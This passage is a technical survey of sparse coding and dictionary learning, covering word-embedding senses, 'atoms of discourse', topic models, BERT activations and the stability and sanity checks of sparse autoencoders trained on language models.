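In practice, the vectors have too few dimensions to fit every entry, so the errors depend on the method. Levy and Goldberg trained embeddings for about 190,000 words on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. With 1,000 dimensions and $k=5$, word2vec's objective came within about 7% of its optimum, whereas an SVD of the corresponding table, with negative entries set to zero, missed it by 95%. Word2vec's objective gives more weight to frequent pairs, while SVD weights all entries equally. The two did about equally well at judging which words are similar. On grammatical analogies such as "good is to best as smart is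 to smartest", word2vec's accuracy was 63% and the best count-based method's was 47%. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the weighting helped, because these analogies depend on very common words such as "the" and "had".

An embedding is therefore a model in a limited sense, because the regularities it captures come from the corpus. The size of the context window, the weighting and the number of dimensions determine which of these regularities the compression preserves. They can include geometric shapes as well as groups of words. For example, the embeddings of the months of the year form a circle, which can be predicted from a normalized co-occurrence matrix alone.

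### Sparse codes for existing word vectors

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to four existing sets of word vectors. One was GloVe, another widely used embedding based on co-occurrence counts. Sparse coding expanded its vectors from 300 numbers per word to 3,000, of which 91% were zero.

Faruqui and colleagues used a word intrusion test to measure whether the new dimensions were easier to interpret. They took four of the top-ranked words on one dimension and added a word that ranked low on it but high on some other dimension. Three judges then tried to spot the intruder. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", for example, the intruder is "identity". The judges were right 57% of the time for the original vectors and 71% of the time for the sparse ones, compared with 20% for guessing.

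The original coordinates are a weak baseline, however. Rotating all the word and context vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so if an embedding depends only on dot products, its individual coordinates have no special meaning. The test shows that sparse coding finds better axes than arbitrary ones, but it doesn't compare sparse coding with other ways of choosing axes, such as ICA.

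The sparse vectors also scored 4.2 points higher on average in word similarity and text classification tasks. Sparse coding computes them from the original vectors alone, so it cannot have added facts about the words. It probably put existing information into a form that the simple classifiers in these tests could use.

Another approach is to build the dictionary from things that already have names, rather than learning atoms and naming them afterwards. *Word Equations* (2020) describes each word as a sparse weighted sum of other words and grammatical properties. For example, "carbon" is 0.79 of "nitrogen" plus 0.3 of "fossil", 0.13 of "wood" and many smaller terms. Every term has a label, but the sum may still not make sense. The description of "reefs" sensibly includes "islands", "rocks" and "oysters", but also small negative amounts of "demon" and "witches".

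### Why a word's vector is an average of its senses

A word with several meanings has only one vector in a standard embedding. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) concluded that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had, and that sparse coding can recover those sense vectors.

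Their explanation starts from a simple model of how text arises. At each point in a text there is a vector $c$, the discourse, which represents what the text is about at that moment. It drifts slowly as the text goes on, in what mathematicians call a random walk. Each word $w$ has a fixed vector $v_w$, and the probability that it appears is

$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(c\cdot v_w)}{Z_c},$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Words whose vectors point in roughly the same direction as $c$ are much more likely than others. While the discourse is near "clothing", for instance, the text will tend to contain "shoe" and "jacket". For the proof, Arora and colleagues simplify the walk: each window of $n$ words has one discourse, which comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. They also assume that $Z_c$ depends almost entirely on the length of $c$.

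The proof estimates the discourse in two ways. If all we know is that $w$ occurs in a window, Bayes' rule gives an average discourse of

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid w] \approx (\Sigma^{-1}+2I)^{-1}\, v_w .$$

If we know all the words in the window, and their vectors have the average $\bar v$, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid \text{window}] \approx n\,(\Sigma^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}\,\bar v .$$

Averaging the second estimate over all windows that contain $w$ must give the first. Rearranging then gives

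$$v_w \approx T\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\bar v \;\big|\; w \text{ is in the window}\,\big],$$

where $T$ is a matrix that is the same for every word. A word's vector is thus a fixed linear transformation of the average of its surroundings.

The result about senses follows almost at once. Imagine that someone goes through the corpus and relabels every "tie" as either "tie1" (clothing) or "tie2" (a drawn match). The windows that contain "tie" are the windows for "tie1" and "tie2" put together, so their average is a weighted average of the two separate averages. Since $T$ is linear, the same holds for the vectors:

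$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{tie1}} + \frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\, v_{\text{tie2}},$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of occurrences. If 600 of 1,000 occurrences refer to clothing, that sense has a weight of 0.6. The approximation improves as the corpus grows.

Arora and colleagues tested the first half of the theory by fitting $T$ on two thirds of the vocabulary and using it to predict the GloVe vectors of the remaining words from the words around them in Wikipedia. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Without $T$, the similarity was about 0.58. The matrix mainly shrinks the directions associated with very common words such as "with" and "the", which would otherwise dominate the average.

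In this account, a word's vector is a superposition of senses simply because the embedding has only one vector per spelling, which combines all uses of that spelling. So overlapping directions in a set of vectors are not, on their own, evidence that a system has learned to store many features efficiently.

### Two thousand atoms of discourse

Knowing that the vector for "tie" is a sum doesn't tell us what the parts are, since any vector is a sum of others in infinitely many ways. The extra information has to come from the rest of the vocabulary. The clothing sense of "tie" should lie near "shoe" and "jacket", so one shared direction can serve all three. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for a single dictionary that describes every word at once:

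$$\min_{A,\,z}\; \sum_w \Big\| v_w - \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_{w,j}\, a_j \Big\|_2^2 \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero coefficients per word.}$$

This is sparse coding with a limit on the number of coefficients instead of a penalty on their size. The word vectors had 300 dimensions and came from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion words. The dictionary had about 2,000 atoms, which Arora and colleagues call atoms of discourse, and each word could use at most five of them.

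They read each atom by listing the words whose vectors lie closest to it. The atoms for "tie" and "spring" are these:

| Word | Words closest to each atom |
|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt |
| | season, teams, winning, league |
| | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, clinching |
| | wires, cables, wiring, electrical |
| | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto |
| spring | beginning, until, months, earlier |
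| | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers |
| | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant |
| | creek, brook, river, fork |
| | humid, winters, summers, warm |

The first atom for "tie" is clearly the article of clothing. The second and third, league seasons and drawn matches, both concern sport and split what a dictionary would probably treat as one meaning. The atom about wires could reflect the physical act of tying. The one about opera singers looks like a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two are often wrong. For "spring", one atom is a mechanical part and another is a stream, but the other three all relate to the season, as a time of year, a time for flowers and weather. No atom covers jumping. The atoms describe the kinds of text in which a word occurs, which only partly match its senses.

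The limit of five atoms per word comes partly from geometry. The atoms that the algorithm chooses for a word tend to point in quite different directions, so their squared coefficients sum to at most roughly the squared length of the word's vector. With more atoms, some coefficients must be small and therefore hard to tell from noise. Allowing more atoms for frequent words brought no improvement. When Arora and colleagues ran the algorithm several times from different random starts and merged nearly identical atoms, the combined dictionary still had about 2,000. Most coefficients were positive, although nothing required it. The researchers suggest this is because a word's occurrences are easier to explain by the topics that produce it than by those that don't.

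About 100 of the atoms made no sense. Arora and colleagues filtered these out by looking for atoms that a large number of words used or that no word lay close to. They think such atoms absorb patterns that their model of text leaves out, such as those due to grammar and very common words. People who call the dictionary interpretable usually mean the remaining 95% or so. A readable dictionary also doesn't prove that the word vectors are sparse by nature, because the algorithm will describe any vector with at most five atoms, and GloVe vectors show only modest sparse structure.

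### Pseudowords, dictionary senses and a police lineup

The senses of real words have no true vectors to compare with, so Arora and colleagues made artificial words with known senses. They picked random pairs of words, replaced every occurrence of either word with a single made-up token, and trained a vector for that token. The theory predicts that this vector is the frequency-weighted average of the two original words' vectors. The cosine similarity between the predicted and trained vectors was about 0.9 with 10 pairs, and still above 0.7 with 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary.

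Even in the easiest case, the squared error was about 30% of the predicted vector's squared length. The cosine similarity may also overstate how well the theory fits, because two randomly chosen words often differ greatly in frequency. The prediction is then close to the vector of the more common word, which makes a high similarity easier to achieve.

A second test used real senses from WordNet, a lexical database that gives a definition and example sentences for each sense. Arora and colleagues turned this text into a vector for each sense and measured the cosine between the word's own vector and the space spanned by its sense vectors. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the embedding. A random vector in 300 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a space spanned by three others. The random vector is a weak baseline, because the definitions of a word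 are likely to contain words that often occur near it anyway. Comparing each word with the senses of a closely related word would have been a more demanding test.

Both people and algorithms can take the third test, the police lineup. It uses 200 words with 704 senses between them. Eight related words represent each sense; for one sense of "bat", they include "nocturnal", "wing" and "cave". For each word, the test mixes the true senses with senses of other words, 20 in all, and the task is to pick out the true ones. When the algorithm chose four senses per word, 65% of its choices were correct (its precision), and it found 75% of the true senses (its recall). Random choices would have been right about 18% of the time. The algorithm performed similarly to non-native graduate students who had used English for 7 to 10 years.

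The atoms account for only part of this result. Two thousand atoms are too coarse to distinguish all the senses in WordNet, so the scoring combines each atom with the vector of the word itself. The scores also depend on the embedding. They were a few points lower with GloVe, but with the sparse vectors of Murphy and colleagues, precision fell by 25 points and recall by 28. In a separate test of word similarity in context, the atoms gave a correlation of 0.652 with human ratings, compared with 0.573 for plain GloVe vectors and 0.657 for the best earlier method, which trained separate vectors for each sense.

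### Atoms compared with topics

Lists such as "membrane, mitochondria, cytoplasm" or "orchestra, conductor, symphony" resemble the output of topic models, the best known of which is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), from 2003. In LDA, each topic assigns a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each document has its own mix of topics. The model produces each word by picking a topic according to the document's mix and then a word according to that topic's probabilities. If a document is 70% about music and 30% about law, its expected word frequencies are 0.7 times those of the music topic plus 0.3 times those of the law topic.

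A topic model is a kind of dictionary, with topics as atoms and a document's topic proportions as coefficients. LDA represents each document with proportions that must be positive and add up to 1. Arora and colleagues represent words instead, and their coefficients have no such constraint. They found that their atoms were fairly fine-grained, including one for horse racing and another for violent or accidental deaths. Not all the atoms are topics in the everyday sense. One atom's closest words are "slapping", "pulling", "plucking" and "squeezing", which have little subject matter in common but are all things people do with their hands.

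Arora and colleagues report that the discourse vector at a typical place in a text is roughly a combination of three or four atoms, much as a document in LDA is a mix of topics.

Sparse coding is also closely related to clustering. If each word could use only one atom, with its coefficient fixed at 1, the objective would be the same as in k-means clustering, which assigns each word to the nearest cluster centre. Allowing each word five atoms lets the clusters overlap, so "tie" can belong with both "trousers" and "goalless".

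### From words to words in context

A standard word embedding gives "left" the same vector in "she left the room" and "her left hand", but a language model's activations differ between the two. Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, applied sparse coding to such activations in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), 25 years after Olshausen and Field had applied it to photographs. They built on earlier work on static embeddings, which had described "apple" as 0.09 "dessert", 0.11 "organism", 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile & IT" and 0.42 "other". They looked for a similar description of the vectors inside BERT, a language model whose 12 layers each produce 768 numbers per word.

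BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so what one layer computes tends to remain present in later ones. Yun and colleagues therefore learned a single dictionary for all the layers, which let them follow an atom from layer to layer. They used non-negative coefficients and gave less weight to frequent words, which would otherwise have dominated the atoms.

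One atom responded to "left". At the input, its coefficient was about the same for the verb as for other uses. By layer 2 it was higher for the verb, and by layer 4 it separated the two almost completely. A simple classifier using only this coefficient identified the verb with a precision of 97.2% and a recall of 95.8%, slightly better overall than a version of BERT that others had trained to label parts of speech. The comparison slightly favors the atom, because Yun and colleagues chose it for its response to "left" and fitted the classifier to that single distinction.

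Atoms that became strong in later layers tended to represent longer patterns. Yun and colleagues inspected one atom's 200 strongest activations in each of several layers. The share that came from a measurement followed by a conversion in brackets, such as inches and then centimetres, was 0% in layers 4 and 6, 64.5% in layer 8 and 95.5% in layer 10. Another atom responded to strings of adjectives. In one sentence, its coefficient was 9.5 with the original adjectives, 9.2 with similar ones and 8.2 with negative ones. It fell to 5.3 when a placeholder for unknown words replaced most of the adjectives, and to 0 in an unrelated sentence.

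None of these patterns could appear in a dictionary for static word vectors, which do not change with the sentence. But they could still be features of the data. The words next to "left" often show whether it is a verb, and Wikipedia articles regularly put brackets after a measurement. Yun and colleagues did not run the same analysis on an untrained network or on simple summaries of the neighbouring words, so their experiment can't separate what BERT learned from what was already in the text.

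### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

*Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) derives the loss of a sparse autoencoder from a version of LDA in which a document is an embedding vector instead of a list of words. This vector is the sum of many small contributions plus noise. Each contribution is a small step of random length in the direction of one topic, which is drawn from the document's mix of topics as in LDA.

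When there are very many contributions and each is very small, they add up to a smooth total. The embedding is then approximately $x \approx Az$ with $z = s\,\theta$, where the columns of $A$ are the topic directions, $\theta$ is the document's mix of topics and $s$ is the overall strength. Finding the most probable $s$ and $\theta$ for a given embedding means minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x-Az\|_2^2 + \beta s + (1-\kappa)\log s + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k ,$$

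where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\beta$ and $\kappa$ set the distribution of the overall strength, and the $\alpha_k$ set how evenly documents mix their topics. If $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ equal 1, both logarithms drop out. Since the proportions in $\theta$ add up to 1, $s$ is just the sum of the coefficients. What remains is a squared error plus a penalty on that sum, which is the standard loss of a sparse autoencoder.

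A weak point in the derivation is that Girrbach and Akata take $\kappa$ to be large so that they can replace the random mix of contributions with the document's underlying mix $\theta$, but then set it to 1 to obtain the familiar penalty. The result is also less specific to topics than the title suggests, because Olshausen and Field had already obtained the same penalty in 1996 by assuming that each coefficient has an exponential distribution, with no topics involved. A sparse autoencoder's loss is therefore as compatible with a model in which images consist of edges as it is with a topic model.

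The approach works well in practice. Girrbach and Akata trained sparse autoencoders on embeddings of news stories, reviews and tweets, assigned words to each latent and merged the latents into topics. They then tested whether a language model could pick out the odd word from six when the other five came from the same topic. With 50 topics, it was right 54% of the time, compared with 45% for topics from the best competing method. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Some of the topics' coherence may come from the merging step, which can use word2vec or GloVe vectors to choose which latents to combine.

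Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are themes that combine to describe an embedding, rather than separate controls for steering a model's behavior. This would help explain why attempts to steer models with single latents have often had disappointing results. But their conclusion doesn't follow from the derivation, which covers only how the autoencoder represents vectors. A direction that marks a theme in the text could also help the network choose its next word. Girrbach and Akata also note that document embeddings contain information about sentiment, length and style, so even on their account some latents may not be themes.

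## How much of a dictionary comes from the method

A readable dictionary doesn't confirm any one model of the data, because a sparse autoencoder's loss is compatible with very different models. For some datasets, any method that describes the data sparsely enough must find the same atoms, but for others the atoms depend on the constraint, the size of the dictionary or the random initialization.

### When the data determine the atoms

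Suppose that the data are $x = As$, where $A$ is a square, invertible dictionary and the coefficients in $s$ are independent Gaussians with variance 1. A Gaussian distribution with mean zero depends only on its covariance, which here is $AA^{\top}$. For any rotation $R$,

$$(AR)(AR)^{\top} = A\,RR^{\top}A^{\top} = AA^{\top}.$$

The rotated dictionary $AR$ therefore gives exactly the same distribution as $A$, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. PCA returns a single answer only because it also requires the atoms to be perpendicular.

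In 1994, Pierre Comon showed that this ambiguity disappears if there are as many atoms as dimensions, the coefficients are independent, and at most one of them is Gaussian. The atoms are then unique apart from their order, sign and length. One Gaussian coefficient is allowed because a rotation needs at least two, which can be rotated together without changing the distribution of the data.

Comon's result requires independence but not sparsity, and it does not cover overcomplete dictionaries. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) instead assumed that each code has at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. They also assumed, much as Peng and colleagues do, that no point has two such codes under the true dictionary. They proved that a suitable set of data points then has only one $k$-sparse description, apart from the order and scale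 of the atoms, so any algorithm that reproduces those points with codes this sparse has found the true dictionary.

With $k = 1$, every data point lies on a line through one of the atoms, so a second dictionary of the same size can describe all the points only if it has an atom on each line. With $k = 2$, the points fill planes, each spanned by a pair of atoms, and the atoms lie where the planes cross. The guarantee requires enough points from every plane. Drawing $k+1$ random codes for each possible combination of $k$ atoms is sufficient. For 10 atoms used two at a time, that means 135 points. For 192 atoms, the size of Olshausen and Field's dictionary, used ten at a time, it means more than $10^{17}$. Far fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, and it also assumes data without noise.

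Photographs do not meet these conditions exactly, but one experiment with them gave the result the theorem suggests. Hillar and Sommer describe using a random matrix to compress 16-by-16 patches to half as many numbers, then applying sparse coding to the compressed patches. The resulting atoms looked like noise, but correlating their coefficients with the original patches recovered the familiar edge filters. Each patch kept the same code even though the atoms looked different, which is good evidence that the images determine the code.

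### One set of faces, three dictionaries

The choice of constraint can greatly affect the dictionary. In 1999, Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied three methods to the same 2,429 photographs of faces. Each method approximated the table of images as $X \approx AZ$ with 49 atoms, but the methods put different constraints on $A$ and $Z$.

| Method | Constraint | Atoms learned from faces |
|---|---|---|
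| Vector quantization | Each face uses exactly one atom, with coefficient 1 | Prototypes of whole faces |
| PCA | Atoms are perpendicular, and numbers may be negative | Patterns of light and dark across the whole face |
| Non-negative matrix factorization | No negative numbers in the atoms or coefficients | Parts such as eyes, noses and mouths |

For example, suppose a dataset has three pictures of two pixels each: (1, 0) is an eye, (0, 1) is a mouth, and (1, 1) is both together. If neither atoms nor coefficients can be negative, the only two atoms that can build all three pictures are the parts, (1, 0) and (0, 1). PCA chooses the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). These can also rebuild the pictures exactly, but the second direction, an eye minus a mouth, has no obvious meaning. Vector quantization needs three prototypes, one for each picture.

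The parts that Lee and Seung found depended on both the non-negativity constraint and how the images had been prepared. Their photographs were carefully aligned, so an eye fell on roughly the same pixels in each one. In 2004, the computer scientist Patrik Hoyer pointed out that the same method gives whole-face atoms for a collection of faces that were less closely aligned.

### Many objectives, the same edges

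Patches of natural scenes behave quite differently, because a wide range of methods find the same atoms in them. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, traced this to a learning rule that many models share. In Hebbian learning, a connection changes according to the activity at both of its ends. For a unit with weights $w$ and input $x$, the rule is

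$$\Delta w \propto x\, f(w^{\top}x),$$

and if the length of $w$ stays fixed, it increases the average of $F(w^{\top}x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$. With $f(u) = u^3$, for example, $F(u) = u^4/4$, so on whitened data the rule searches for high kurtosis. Brito and Gerstner showed that one-unit versions of sparse coding with several different penalties, ICA and some models of how synapses change all have this form. They differ only in $f$.

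The two researchers tried ten functions on whitened patches. Seven led to localized, oriented filters, and reversing the sign of any of these seven functions gave random-looking patterns. A linear $f$ led to no particular filter, since whitening makes the variance equal in every direction. The other two functions were symmetric and produced localized filters without an orientation.

This is probably because localized edges have coefficients with longer tails than other filters do. Any function that rewards long tails will select them, whatever its exact shape, while the reversed functions favor the shortest tails. Brito and Gerstner also found that localized filters need neither an overcomplete dictionary nor sparse activity. In their simulations, the choice of function mainly affected whether edges appeared at all, and what the edges looked like depended on the images.

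Adam Coates, Honglak Lee and Andrew Ng reported in 2011 that k-means clustering, which has no explicit sparsity penalty, also produces edges when applied to whitened image patches. K-means is a form of vector quantization, the method that produced whole-face prototypes for Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung, so the same method can produce very different atoms depending on the data. Preprocessing also matters, because without whitening k-means mostly produces coarse patterns that resemble each other.

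This agreement shows that edges are a robust property of natural scenes, and means that finding edges in a system, including the visual cortex, is poor evidence about that system's goal.

### How much redundancy the edges remove

One proposed goal, from Barlow, was to make signals less redundant. ICA is designed to do this directly, but in 2006 Matthias Bethge found that its extra gain over methods that remove only pairwise correlations was below 2% for every patch size he tested. Eichhorn and colleagues, including Bethge, then made a more thorough comparison, measuring redundancy by multi-information, which extends mutual information to more than two coefficients. The joint entropy is very hard to estimate, but it is the same for every method if all the filter matrices have determinant 1, so comparing methods requires only the entropies of the individual coefficients.

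ICA removed only about 3% more redundancy than a randomly chosen set of decorrelating filters, for both gray and color images. Earlier studies had put ICA's advantage at about 20% for gray images and more than 100% for color. Eichhorn and colleagues could not fully explain the discrepancy because many of those studies gave too little detail, but they noted that entropy estimates based on kurtosis easily exaggerate redundancy. ICA also needed more bits than PCA to reach a given reconstruction error.

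Edge filters have much higher kurtosis than other filters yet save so little partly because photographs vary in contrast. Suppose a whitened patch is $x = r\,g$, where $g$ is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction and $r$ is the contrast of the whole patch. If $r^2$ is 0.2 for half the patches and 1.8 for the rest, the kurtosis is $3(\mathbb{E}[r^4]-1) = 1.92$ in every direction. Such data are far from Gaussian, but rotating the filters changes nothing, so there are still no preferred atoms. Comon's theorem doesn't apply because the coefficients are dependent. They all tend to be large in a high-contrast patch. Eichhorn and colleagues found that a model of this general kind, with only two parameters and no preferred directions, fitted photographs significantly better than ICA's model of independent coefficients.

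Many learning rules produce edges from real photographs, so the statistics of those photographs must favor edges somewhat. But this bias accounts for little of the redundancy, so a dictionary can be highly reproducible and still miss most of the higher-order structure in the data.

The criticism applies to linear filters with as many outputs as inputs, not to overcomplete sparse codes. Barlow later used the term "redundancy exploitation" to make clear that he did not mean compression. The total amount of higher-order redundancy in natural images is also uncertain. One estimate put it at a fifth of pairwise redundancy, but left out dependencies between pixels more than three apart. Later work that included them found substantially more.

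### Different seeds, different latents

The loss of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is not convex, so two training runs can settle on different dictionaries even if they process the same activations in the same order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, which determines their random starting weights. They then paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by atoms gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

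With 131,000 latents on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared between two runs. With about 33,000 latents on a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and even across nine runs about 35% of latents appeared in just one. Many unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to the latent it was matched with in the other run was only 0.10. Someone who trained just one SAE could miss that latent or wrongly assume that any SAE would find it.

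The design of the SAE affects how much the dictionaries from two runs overlap. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap when the dictionary was larger and when more latents could be active at once. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients had more overlap between runs than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest coefficients.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for each latent in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and checked how often each atom reappeared in the other runs with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, an atom reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of atoms were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures suggest greater stability than Paulo and Belrose's, partly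 because the comparison uses only the atoms, not the encoder weights, and partly because the model is small and the dictionary fairly small.

Greater stability came with worse reconstruction. With the ordinary penalty and about 62 active latents, only 0.3% of atoms were unstable, but the SAE reproduced 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK with 64 active latents.

The unstable latents also matter less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed latents from the reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next word. Removing unstable latents worsened predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents because those were active less often. Unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

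The unstable atoms are not just noise, however, because together those from one run span much the same part of the activation space as those from another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data made from 100 known atoms in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs recovered the other 80 atoms almost perfectly, but a latent in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing. The uniqueness condition fails in a plane with this many atoms, so a point there can have two different sparse descriptions. Which axes an SAE learns within the plane therefore depends on its random start, although the plane itself comes from the data.

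Many of the stable latents probably reflect something in the activations. The same procedure produces far fewer of them on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the method alone does not explain the agreement.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

A method can make the same mistake on every run, so agreement between runs doesn't prove accuracy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested four types of SAE on artificial data with a known dictionary. The dictionary had 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. The SAEs had the right number of latents and level of sparsity.

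When all the atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none, although they reproduced about 67% of the variance. Among these, BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch of inputs, found 3 of the 3,200 atoms. The task is demanding because, even when the dictionary is known, the standard guarantee for recovering sparse codes, which Hillar and Sommer cite, requires at least a constant times $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. Here that expression is about 101, and there are only 100 dimensions. But since TopK succeeded, the data contained enough information, and the other three failed because of how they work.

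In a more realistic version, some atoms were active in about 6% of samples and others in only 3 per million. All four types of SAE now reproduced about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the other three between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Both the data and the method contribute to the low recovery. Rare atoms provide few examples to learn from, and using a latent for one does little to reduce a loss based on total error.

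Real activations have no known dictionary to compare against, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when its training is restricted. In one version, the atoms were fixed in random directions and only the encoder was trained. In another, the encoder weights stayed random. In a third, the atoms could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents on the language model Gemma-2-2B. The probing test checks whether a single latent can identify a concept such as a person's profession, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test checks whether swapping latents changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

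| Version | Variance reproduced | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE with atoms kept near their starting values also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual tests are not enough to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and they present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs in general.

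Their summary that the baselines match trained SAEs is a little too strong, because it uses the best baseline for each test and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across the models and layers they tried, full training gave significantly better reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20.

The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by up to 37 degrees. Because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, the atom can then have a similarity of 0.6 with almost any direction that training favors, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of about 0.31, and the probing score then fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The general criticism therefore still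 holds, but these dictionaries had learned a good deal.

The version with fixed atoms is more informative about interpretability scores. Its encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, and the score depends only on that. A latent can therefore have a clear description while its atom points in an arbitrary direction. When the encoder weights were random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The fixed atoms still depended on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the activations. When they drew directions evenly from the whole space instead, the variance reproduced fell from 57% to 43%.

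### More data brings closer agreement

Another possible cause of unstable dictionaries is too little training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They used nearly the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

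| Training tokens | Latents shared with the 500-million-token SAE: BatchTopK | Same, for an SAE with the ordinary penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to that of the large run from the start, and in many settings interpretability scores were higher for the SAEs trained on less data. Someone looking only at these measures could stop training when most of the BatchTopK dictionary would still change with more data.

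Some of the agreement may come from the runs' starting weights rather than from the data. In two of the three pairs of matching latents that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, both latents have the same index number, which would be very unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. If they did, the shared start could have kept some latents alike, and the figures would overstate how well runs with different starting weights agree.

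Ghosh and colleagues also proved a theorem that separates the possible causes of disagreement. As the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will learn the same latents as one trained on all of it if both minimize the same loss, the average loss on each sample approaches its true value, and training comes close to the best solution. All the best solutions must also have the same latents, apart from their order, a condition called identifiability. More data reduces the sampling error, but if solutions with different latents are equally good, the SAEs can still learn different ones. The GPT-2 experiments are consistent with this. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

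### Curves that many latents share

Curved structure is one likely source of equally good solutions. No single direction can represent a circle, such as the one the months form in word embeddings. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small SAEs on points from a circle of radius 1. Four latents were enough to reconstruct the points, but SAEs with 8 or 24 latents had a slightly lower loss. Each latent covered a short arc.

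The penalty on the coefficients explains this. If a point lies halfway between two neighboring atoms, each at an angle $\delta$ from it, the coefficients that describe it exactly add up to $1/\cos\delta$. This sum is 1.41 with 4 evenly spaced atoms, 1.08 with 8 and 1.01 with 24. More atoms always lower the penalty, though by less each time. Rotating the whole set of atoms gives another dictionary with the same loss. The division of the data's circle into 8 or 24 pieces comes from the SAE.

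Tiling could also use up latents that might have represented other features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE with 100 million latents on data with one very common curved feature and many rarer simple ones. In the worst case, the SAE found only 3 million features because the curved one took up most of the latents. They leave open whether this happens with real networks. When the points also varied in distance from the center, their small SAEs stopped tiling and used only about two latents per dimension. This may be because a latent becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold, and a wider arc of points passes that threshold farther from the center, so the latent can't keep to one narrow tile.

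Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for tiling in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Its activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colors lie on smooth curves or surfaces. The five types of SAE they trained spread each curve or surface over many partly redundant latents, more than the number of dimensions it occupies. In most of the SAEs, some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, and others carried information about the decade. Someone who read these latents one at a time would not see that they belong to a single ordered sequence.

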